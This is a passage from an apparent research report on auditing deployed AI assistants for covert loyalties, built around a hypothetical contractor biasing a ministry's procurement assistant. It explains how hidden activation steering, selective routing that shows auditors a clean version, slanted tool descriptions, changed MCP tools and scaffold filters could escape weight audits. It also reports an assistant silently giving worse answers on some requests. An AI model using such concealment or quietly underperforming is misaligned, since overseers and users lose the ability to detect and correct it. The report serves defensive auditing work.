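There is no publicly documented case of anyone secretly steering a deployed assistant toward a principal through its activations or logits. Camargo says the paper shows that such steering is feasible but is not evidence of misconduct. The 2025 suggestion that xAI might have adjusted Grok's output probabilities remains speculation.

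Activation steering would probably not be a developer's first choice. The technology blogger Sean Goedecke notes that AI companies train a model when they want it to behave in some way, and that people who reach a closed model through an API cannot steer its activations because they have no access to them. The contractor could steer a model only by running an open one on its own machines. Free software such as *AI Steerability 360* (2026) has made that easier, though a contractor in this position could also train an adapter or just write a sentence in the system prompt.

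Steering would leave less evidence than either. A steering vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, and it adds no text to the context for a user to extract. An operator can also turn it off between requests, so an auditor needs a log of past run-time settings as well as past prompts.

### What each check finds

| Check | Result if the software steers the model |
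|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | It matches the original. |
| Complete log of the context | It looks normal, because steering adds no text. |
| Tests of the same weights in the auditor's own software | The model behaves fairly. |
| Comparison of the assistant's answers with those from that clean copy | With enough answers, a difference can appear, but not its cause. |
| Inspection of the inference code and its settings | The added vector or altered scores are there to read. |

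Comparing the deployed system with a clean copy requires running both with the same context and sampling settings. Even then, a watermark could cause a harmless difference. Researchers have designed statistical tests for detecting substituted models that make such comparisons more systematic.

No amount of testing from outside is guaranteed to identify the cause, and Camargo gives a short proof. Let $P(w)$ be the clean model's probability for each token $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be any other set of probabilities over the tokens the clean model could have chosen. Adding

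$$\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

to the logit of each token with a non-zero $Q(w)$, and blocking the rest, turns $P$ into exactly $Q$. A retrained model could also produce $Q$ with no steering at all, and a person who saw only the answers could not tell the two systems apart.

If the service reports the token probabilities it actually samples from, the auditor can compare Alder's log-odds in the two systems without collecting thousands of answers. A gap of exactly 0.2 wherever Alder's name could appear would point strongly to a fixed addition, since retraining would be very unlikely to shift the log-odds by the same amount in every sentence. A steering module that adapts to the context would not leave this pattern.

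Inspecting the code is the only check in the table that finds the mechanism itself. It depends on the contractor showing the auditor the code that actually serves the ministry. Signed statements from the hardware, known as attestation, could help confirm that the contractor has done so.

An operator can also make steering permanent by writing it into the model's parameters. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix $W$ and may then add a list of constants $b$, called a bias term. As Xu and colleagues show, adding a constant steering vector is the same as changing that term:

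$$Wh+b+a\,v = Wh+(b+a\,v)$$

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) adds that the matrix $W$ cannot absorb a constant vector, because its contribution depends on the input. The edit therefore needs a bias term. Many open models have no bias term at the relevant layers, so the edit would add a new entry to the weight file.

A different kind of steering strengthens a direction $d$ only as far as it is already present in the activations, and this does fit into the matrices:

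$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

Glass and colleagues used it to make five open models answer more briefly. When the models were asked for short explanations, their average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

Either edit changes the hash of the weight file. The auditor can subtract the original weights, as with a merged adapter. This recovers the vector if the operator edited the bias terms, or leaves a difference of rank 1 if the operator edited the matrices. The auditor can then add the recovered direction to a clean copy of the model, run the two bids again, and see whether the recommendation moves toward Alder.

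## Does every user get the same model?

The checks described so far assume that the auditor reaches the same system as the official. Large AI services often break that assumption, usually for ordinary reasons. In the formula for the assistant's answer, the router chose a configuration from the request alone. In practice it may also use $u$, what the service knows about the user, such as the subscription, the location and how many questions the person has already asked that day:

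$$k = R\big(F_{\text{in}}(x),\,u\big)$$

The memory $m$ in the context also differs between users, so two officials can type the same words and get answers from different systems.

| Cause | What decides which system answers | What a new test account could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The content of the message, and sometimes the user's remaining allowance | Models that only certain questions reach |
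| A/B test | A random draw, usually made once per account | Any version that went to other accounts |
| Subscription tier | What the user or employer pays | The models and limits of other tiers |
| Memory | The user's earlier conversations | Whatever the service has inferred about a regular user |

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random share of its users and compares their results with everyone else's. The software typically assigns versions by account number, so each person keeps the same version. An auditor who asks about Alder and Birch a thousand times from one account may therefore see only one of the versions in use.

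### Routers in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. In the system card, OpenAI describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reach their usage limit, smaller "mini" models take over. At launch, OpenAI gave Plus subscribers more usage and Pro subscribers a version with extended reasoning. An official who had reached the usage limit might therefore have a mini model compare the bids, while a colleague with a Pro account used the extended reasoning version.

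OpenAI continuously trains its router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer, so it may route the same question differently a month later even if nobody has edited a rule.

A router could favour Alder by sending tenders to a biased model or adapter, or by sending questions about the firm's defects to a model too weak to find them.

The model name a user picks from a menu appears to be weak evidence of which model wrote a particular answer. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that, to protect users, it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. In a later statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if asked.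 The Decoder reports that users had identified a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety", and that Turley's description covered sensitive and emotional topics in general.

### Claude Fable 5's visible and hidden limits

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to everyone else. Both have the same weights, so an auditor could not determine from a hash of the weight file which one a customer was using. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

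Fable 5 uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that it would tell users whenever this happened and that it affected less than 5% of sessions. The switch is automatic in the apps, but the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus.

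One safeguard was originally invisible to users. When a request concerned building frontier AI models, such as designing systems for large training runs, Fable 5 gave a worse answer without saying so. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Anthropic's list of methods: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". In this report's terms, these are altered context, activation steering and something like an adapter. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and by 11 June it had changed the safeguard to hand these requests to Opus openly.

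Whether this was a covert loyalty is debatable. Anthropic had disclosed the policy publicly, though in a 319-page document, and said it was concerned about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Critics such as Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. It seems fairest to call the restriction partly disclosed, because people could learn that the policy existed but couldn't tell when it had affected an answer they received. The restriction also happened to suit Anthropic commercially.

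Critics found the safeguard by reading the system card. Testing would have been a slow way for an auditor to find it. An auditor sampling Fable's traffic at random would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that the safeguard affected, and would then have had to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been.

### What ChatGPT's memory does to election answers

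ChatGPT's memory uses a user's earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even when the user never asked ChatGPT to remember anything. An auditor's new account has no such history.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how researchers measured the effect on the real accounts of 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races. They ran the audit between 31 October and 3 November, just before the midterm elections. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, and the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then asked each participant's own account about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news. It asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

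Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. ChatGPT's answer to the same question varies each time, so the gap in slant between two answers without memory serves as a baseline. The gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this baseline, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party.

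This is a small shift. If slant scores followed a bell curve, a random answer with memory would lean further toward the user's side than a random answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quoted an earlier account in which memory also changed how answers were structured, including their citations of government websites. But in their post of 18 November, the researchers reported no substantial differences in sources. They call their results preliminary.

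The audit provides no evidence of loyalty to a third party. Answers shifted toward Democratic views for Democrats and Republican views for Republicans, so they followed only the user's views. A covert loyalty would shift answers the same way for everyone, or at least in a direction that served the third party.

The audit measured a difference that API tests would miss. When the Convovo study found that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always picked Democrats, OpenAI replied that a test of a developer interface did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The objection is reasonable, but it also means that an API test that found no problem would not show that ChatGPT has none.

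The Princeton researchers note that even with memory switched off, models can often still see a person's full name, approximate location and usage data. The experiment therefore measures only what memory adds, and total personalisation may be larger. An assistant that knows who is asking could also act on a covert loyalty only with the few people whose decisions matter to the principal.

### How many test accounts would be enough?

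Suppose the contractor gives a version that favours Alder to a random share $p$ of accounts. The chance that at least one of an auditor's $n$ test accounts receives it is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this comes to 299 accounts, and at 0.1% it comes to 2,995. A patient auditor could manage either.

An auditor who receives the biased version may still not notice it. Suppose the fair version names Alder half the time and the biased version names it 73% of the time. If the auditor asks 20 questions from each of the 299 accounts, an account with the biased version will typically get Alder about 15 times, but about six accounts with the fair version will also get it at least 15 times by chance. With 100 questions per account, or almost 30,000 in total, the biased version will name Alder about 73 times, and the fair version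 will very rarely name it more than 66 times.

The calculation fails if someone chooses which accounts get the biased version. Suppose it goes only to the 40 officials who evaluate road tenders, on a service with ten million accounts. Even an auditor who could test existing accounts at random would need to test about 749,000 to have a 95% chance of reaching one of the 40. An auditor who opens new accounts has no chance, because the new accounts don't belong to those officials.

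Someone could also do the reverse and show the clean version only to inspectors. In March 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber had done something similar with a tool called Greyball, which it used to identify city officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Clues included repeatedly opening the app near government offices and using a payment card linked to an institution such as a police credit union. While ordinary passengers saw the real app, the people Uber tagged saw a false version that showed cars that did not exist or none available, and they struggled to get a ride.

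Inspectors tagged by Uber's Greyball tool would have found nothing inconsistent if they had compared notes only with each other. The newspaper learned of the tool from current and former employees, who also supplied documents, and Uber then said it would stop using it against local regulators. The precedent suggests that auditors of a selectively deployed AI system should also interview staff and protect those who speak, since tests from an account that looks like an auditor's may be the least likely to reveal a problem.

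Nobody has publicly documented an AI company deceiving officials this way. A milder mismatch between the model tested and the model released occurred in April 2025. Meta entered a special variant of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned to please human voters, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a special variant, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The variant's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

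heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not forbid customised models, but Meta did not mention that the results did not apply to the public version. The ministry could be misled in the same way if it approved an assistant after testing a demonstration copy supplied by the contractor.

### Can an outsider tell which model is answering?

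Researchers have developed statistical tests for a related problem, in which a company sells access to one model and quietly serves another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. Let the similarity of two answers to the same prompt be the number of positions at which they match. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

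$$\text{MMD}=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

where $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average similarity of two answers from the trusted copy, $\bar k_{QQ}$ that of two answers from the API, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ that of one answer from each. If answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9, the MMD is $12+12-18=6$. If both sources use the same model in the same way, it should be close to zero. The auditor then works out how often chance alone would produce so large a value.

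With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the weights to save money and adding a watermark. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models as different from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was weakest at detecting a slight loss of numerical precision, and it caught swaps between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

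A service that fails the test may only have added a watermark. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers that misstate which model they offer, warns that passing does not certify faithful service either, because the test covers only the answers collected.

Detection becomes much harder when only some requests go to another model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found that two older tests, including an adapted form of the one by Gao and colleagues, never caught a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. The researchers had first adjusted the tests to tolerate the different settings that honest companies use. Their own method runs the claimed model privately and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

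$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is how unexpected the answer's $t$-th token is under the model, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that value for tokens the model would generate itself at that point. The method adjusts for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and counts the answers whose $z$ is still above 3. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

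The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, doing so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so it might also detect a hidden prompt. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. A narrowly loyal model could be even harder to detect, because those that Lamerton and Roger trained hardly differed from their base models on ordinary chats.

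Other methods use unusual questions. *KBF* (2026) asks about obscure facts on which models tend to disagree, and caught all 155 substitutions it tried without flagging any of 16 honest controls. IRIS, a method described by Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for random numbers, because each model has its own habits in choosing them. It can also estimate the share $\epsilon$ of requests that went to a known substitute:

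$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{\hat f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

where $\hat f$ is the share of unusual answers observed, and $\alpha$ and $q$ are the shares expected from the claimed model and the substitute. If the claimed model gives unusual answers 5% of the time, the substitute 65%, and the service 11%, the estimate is 10%. In tests on pairs of commercial models that were distinct enough to tell apart, IRIS detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average. The paper also cites work showing that someone can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

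All these tests are designed to catch a company cutting costs, which has little reason to route requests by their content, whereas someone helping Alder would have a strong reason to. If the router sends only tender comparisons to the biased model, requests for random numbers will all reach the clean one, and the auditor will estimate the biased model's share of traffic as zero however many requests they send. The test prompts need to be real procurement questions, sent by the people who normally ask them.

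The ministry could follow the Princeton audit's design and ask its procurement officials to let an extension submit pairs of bids from their own accounts. The extension would swap the firms' names, test with memory on and off, and ask each question at least twice. There are only forty officials, so the ministry could test all of them and avoid the sampling problem. If the assistant favours Alder on their accounts but not on new ones, the auditor can ask the contractor for its record of which model, adapter, prompt version and experiment group produced each answer.

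## What hidden instructions can an agent's tools and code carry?

So far, the ministry's assistant has compared two bids that an official gave it. As an agent, it could also search a register for suitable firms, write to them for missing documents and draft the evaluation. To do this, it needs a scaffold, which is the code and prompts that let a model use tools over many steps. The contractor writes or configures the scaffold.

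### How an agent runs

An agent is a model in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a context and sends it to the model, which either writes a final answer or asks for a tool call, such as a search. If the model asks for a call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back. A single request from the user can lead to hundreds of calls. In symbols, each step $i$ is

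$$y_i = G\big(f_{\theta_k+\Delta_k},\,c_i\big), \qquad c_{i+1} = C\big(c_i,\,y_i,\,E(y_i)\big)$$

where $y_i$ is what the model writes, $E$ is the code that carries out the tool call, and $C$ is the code that builds the next context. The model appears only in the first equation. $E$ and $C$ are ordinary software, and they control everything the model receives after the first step.

Much of the text in an agent's context comes from people other than the official, who will seldom see it.

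| Text | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and parameter names | Whoever made the tool, often an outside company |
| Prompts for sub-agents, which are further runs of a model that handle part of the task | The scaffold's developer, or the main model as it works |
| Rule files kept with a project | Anyone who can edit the project's files |
| Notes stored from earlier tasks | The model, or software that summarises its work |

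Codex gathers standing instructions from several sources and puts them in a message with the role "user". If the ministry's agent worked this way, a line about Alder in a shared rule file would have the same authority as the official's question.

The scaffold's code also makes choices that add no instructions to the context:

- It selects the tools the model can use. GitHub, for example, uses software to pick relevant tools in the code editor VS Code, and has cut the core set to 13.
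- It puts those tools in some order.
- It trims long results. If it keeps only the first 20 firms from a search, the sorting rule decides which firms the model can consider.
- It decides which actions need a person's approval. If the agent can write to Alder immediately but needs a manager's permission to write to Birch, Alder has more time to correct its bid.

### One supplier search, two descriptions

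A tool definition is usually a short piece of JSON, a structured text format. The example below is an invented supplier search that uses fields from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

```json
{
  "name": "search_suppliers",
  "description": "Lists registered road builders in a region.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
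      "region": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the province"
      }
    },
    "required": ["region"]
  }
}
```

This description is neutral. Suppose someone adds to it that firms marked as partners have the best delivery record and belong at the top of any shortlist, and that Alder is the only partner. The search code still returns the same firms, but the model now has a reason to put Alder first, and the official sees only the shortlist. The instruction hierarchy gives a tool's results no authority, but the model cannot see the code behind the tool, so it has to take the tool's definition largely on trust.

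A tool's description can also change which search the model runs. Suppose the agent can search either the ministry's register, which lists both firms, or the directory of a trade association that Birch never joined. If the directory's description leads the model to search only there, Birch is excluded before the comparison begins, even if the model then treats every remaining firm fairly.

### How much the wording matters

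The best-known measurements come from *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and edited one tool's description. When the edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective one for the purpose and urged the model to call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. A model could call both tools, but the published totals imply that GPT-4.1 relied on the original alone in 0.6% of cases. At that rate, the agent in the ministry example would almost never search only the register.

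The researchers tried each pair of tools in both orders because position also affects which tool a model uses. When the two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for preferences that nobody had tried to create. Seven models chose among five interchangeable tools in each of ten categories, with the list in five different orders. If $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$ and there are $K$ tools, the bias is

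$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac1K\right|$$

A model that picks one tool 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time scores 0.4, because 40% of its choices would have to change to make the shares equal. The models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of them favoured the same tools, so an auditor who used another company's model as a neutral benchmark might find the same preference in both. Training one model further on text about a single tool strengthened its preference for that tool's provider, so a preference between tools can also reside in the weights.

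These models are old by late-2026 standards. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, changing one part of the tool definition at a time. The parameters, which specify what information the model should supply, mattered most. Among statistically significant effects, a typical change to the parameters shifted the odds of choosing a tool by a factor of about 46 ($e^{3.82}$), compared with about 4 for a change to the name of the tool's server.

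Some of these changes look trivial. When an email tool's address field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose it over an otherwise identical tool only 1% to 10% of the time. With "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like a request for an identification number, which the user had not given. A model might likewise choose a directory that asks for a "company" over a register that asks for a "supplier_id", and someone checking the ministry's tools for promotional language would probably overlook the field name.

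A tool's position still mattered in 2026. When two ordering tools differed only in their names, all five models picked the first at least 92% of the time. But when the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool allowed it, every model chose that tool every time, even when it came second. An official who asks for "all firms in the ministry's register" should therefore be harder to steer than one who asks for "good road builders". Li and colleagues did not test boastful descriptions, so it is unclear how well the sentence that swayed GPT-4.1 would work on current models.

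Blankenstein and colleagues propose that software first filter out unsuitable tools and then choose among the rest at random. This conflicts with how model providers can save money by reusing earlier computation when the start of the context stays the same. Bolin describes an early fault in Codex that listed tools in an inconsistent order and lost this saving. The latest version of the Model Context Protocol recommends a fixed order for the same reason, so a tool listed first may keep that advantage in every conversation.

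### Agents that prefer certain vendors

In March 2026, Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* compared the recommendations of two coding agents in five sample software projects. None of the questions named a product. OpenAI's Codex recommended Statsig, a testing service that OpenAI owns, in 27% of 75 answers. Anthropic's Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never made it the first choice. Claude Code recommended Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought in December 2025, in 63% of 30 answers, compared with 13% for Codex.

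Each agent leaned toward its maker's product, as it would if it had a covert loyalty. But Amplifying calls the gaps correlational and notes that the training data or the amount of documentation could produce them. Claude Code has equally strong preferences for products that Anthropic does not own. In an earlier study, it chose GitHub Actions in 93.8% of answers about automated testing and release, and Stripe in 91.4% of those about payments, according to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*. An auditor could ask the Bun questions of a Claude model released before Anthropic bought Bun. If that model already preferred Bun, the purchase would not explain the preference.

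Ong, in *How AI coding agents choose your stack*, attributes such preferences to a mixture of training data, the project's environment, vendor influence and users' settings. Ong argues that they do not come from the agents' system prompts, which are public and contain little about vendors. The proposed mixture is plausible, but the Amplifying comparison cannot separate the four causes because the two agents differ in both model and scaffold.

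*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) showed shopping agents the same eight products in random positions and found that different models produced very different market shares. The ministry's contractor could therefore change which firm tends to win just by switching to a newer model. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a less obvious influence, the questions an agent asks before it makes a recommendation. An agent that asked the official about bridge experience but never about deadlines would steer the comparison toward Alder.

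### Why an approved tool can change

The contractor doesn't have to write every tool. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools, and other major AI companies have since adopted it. The provider of a tool runs a program called an MCP server. The scaffold fetches the tool definitions from the server, copies them into the context, and sends the model's calls to the server. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

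When the server is remote, its provider can change a definition at any time without touching the ministry's computers. The Model Context Protocol specification allows the set of tools to change over time and to vary with a user's permissions, so an auditor's account may receive a different list from an official's. Servers that support change notices should send them, but only to clients that have asked.

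A person may have approved the tool months earlier. *ETDI* (2025) explains that the software often remembers this approval by the tool's name, without checking the full definition again. If the definition changes but the name stays the same, nobody is asked to approve the tool again. Security researchers call a harmful change of this kind a "rug pull".

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often entries in the public MCP registry change. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address. 40.6% had at least one change that left every identifier the same, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under their old name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

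*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed all the registry's entries, including those with only one version, and found slower change. About 12% changed in some way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Both studies probably miss much of what matters here, because the registry does not record tool definitions. It holds only a blurb of up to 100 characters about each server, while the model reads the longer descriptions that the server sends.

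Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, such as orders to conceal an action from the user, and found none. This is good evidence that crude attacks were rare in the registry. But the scan would have missed disguised instructions or a polite sentence recommending Alder's partners.

### What the defences cover

Pinning a tool means fixing it at the exact version the ministry approved. For software on the contractor's own machines, this fixes both the definition and the code. For a remote tool, the scaffold can store a hash of the approved definition and stop if the hash changes. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, because past changes are a poor guide to which servers need checking. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers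 that changed their descriptions next.

A provider can also sign its tool definitions digitally. A signature shows who issued the text and that nobody has altered it since. This protects against an intruder, but not against a provider that wants to help Alder. It therefore helps to show a person exactly which words have changed and ask them to approve the definition again. Kraishan recommends this for changes of host and wants the registry to keep versions of tool definitions.

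OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address favouritism directly. They ban tool names such as "best" and "official", along with any text that pushes the model toward one plugin over others. They also forbid hidden side effects. But the guidelines apply to plugins published in OpenAI's directory, so they would not cover a private tool that the contractor built for the ministry.

These checks on definitions don't cover the code behind a remote tool. The supplier search could start leaving Birch out of its results while keeping its signed, neutral description. To detect this, the ministry would have to repeat known searches and compare the results with its own register.

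### A sentence for the model or a rule in the code

A scaffold can promote a product regardless of the model's own tendencies. In March 2026, a developer's colleague asked GitHub's Copilot agent to correct a typo in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Copilot fixed the typo but also added a recommendation for Raycast, a productivity app, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI slop is infecting GitHub* (2026). heise's *Advertisement or tip?* reports that the same tip appeared in about 11,000 pull requests, and similar tips for various products in 1.5 million. Raycast apparently had not commissioned the tip. GitHub staff said the tips were meant to teach people about the agent, admitted they were a mistake and removed them.

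The tips had identical wording, and a hidden comment in the text marked where they began. This suggests that ordinary software inserted them from a template. If so, the tips would never have appeared in a test of the model alone, and switching to a more impartial model would not have removed them.

A slanted tool description, by contrast, works only if the model acts on it. The model may ignore it or report it to the official. The effect also varies between models. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 used a tool described as "actively maintained" 4.3 times as often as its rival, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B used it only 1.8 times as often. As with a line in the system prompt, an auditor can delete the suspicious sentence and run the task again.

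Now suppose the scaffold discards every firm with fewer than ten completed bridge contracts before it passes search results to the model. Alder has twelve and Birch has nine. The model never receives Birch's name, so it cannot flag or explain the omission. The auditor could swap names in everything the model received and find no bias in the model. Replacing the model would also leave the rule in place.

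Testing the whole agent could reveal that Birch never reaches the shortlist, but not whether the cause is the model or the code and tools around it. To find out, the auditor can replace the model with a short script that always makes the same tool calls and treats all firms alike. If Birch is still missing, the fault lies in the code or the tools.

### Reading the scaffold

A programmer who reads the scaffold's code can find the line that discards Birch, and the version history can show who added it and when. Many software teams already require code review, in which a second person approves each change. The reviewer still has to ask why the rule exists, because requiring a minimum number of bridge contracts could be sensible when hiring for a bridge but a pretext when the job is resurfacing.

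Some scaffolds are open source, so outsiders can read their code without the company's permission. OpenAI publishes the code for the command-line version of Codex, and Bolin notes that many of the discussions behind its design are also public. An auditor could look up how that agent orders its tools or asks for approval.

The public code does not show everything about a particular installation. A local settings file can replace Codex's basic instructions, and the contractor may have altered its copy of the program. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item. The contractor's log could contain that item, but an auditor at the ministry could not read the item, so the auditor should keep the full conversation from before each replacement.

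## Why does auditing only the weights leave the other places open?

Suppose the ministry hires an auditor who tests its model's weights thoroughly and finds no preference for Alder. The argument that the ministry needs to check more than this has three premises:

1. The assistant's answer depends on every part of the system.
2. An audit of the weights examines only one of those parts.
3. Other people can change the remaining parts after the audit.

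If these premises are true, a clean audit of the weights does not show that the deployed assistant is free of covert loyalties. The argument is good, but each premise needs some qualification.

### Does the answer depend on every part?

It is safer to claim that any part can change the answers to some questions than that every part affects every answer. A tool makes no difference to an answer if the model doesn't call it, and most output filters leave most text unchanged.

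Changes to the software around a model can alter its behavior without changing its weights. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three such changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes earlier poor answers, in August and September 2025, to infrastructure bugs.

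Two studies have compared APIs with chat products more systematically. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times through the API and five times through the chat product. They submitted the API and chat queries within seconds of each other, with memory off and, where possible, tools off. Across nine benchmarks, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. All seven systems did better through the API overall, although the chat product scored higher on some individual benchmarks.

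The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which shows a model two opposite versions of a personal dispute and checks whether it takes the writer's side in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided siding with both writers in 72.6% of cases through the API but in 44.2% in the chat product. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the chat product.

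Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour through the API. For five of the systems, they added system prompts that had circulated publicly. The answers became less consistent between runs, as they were in the chat products, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the answers did not significantly change accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had only a modest effect on one model in one benchmark.

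This is good evidence that an outsider cannot recreate a chat product from its model's API and a copy of its prompt, but weaker evidence about which parts matter. That is because the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model their chat products run. If the weights differed, they caused some of the gap. A weight audit would then have a more basic problem, since the auditor might have examined the wrong weights.

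In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's behaviour through the API and in the chat product over longer conversations. They had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and asked research assistants to grade ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the chat product. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat product showed more negative behaviour. OpenAI's documentation describes the API models in this test as a way to evaluate the chat product, so one would expect them to match it closely.

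Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, so the ratios are rough. Neither study measured loyalty. But the changes in direction are a problem for any auditor who hopes to test through the API and then apply a standard correction.

A well-trained model might compensate for some bad parts of the system. It might refuse a hidden instruction to favour Alder, for example, but it could not make up for a scaffold that removed Birch's bid before the model ran.

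### What does an audit of the weights examine?

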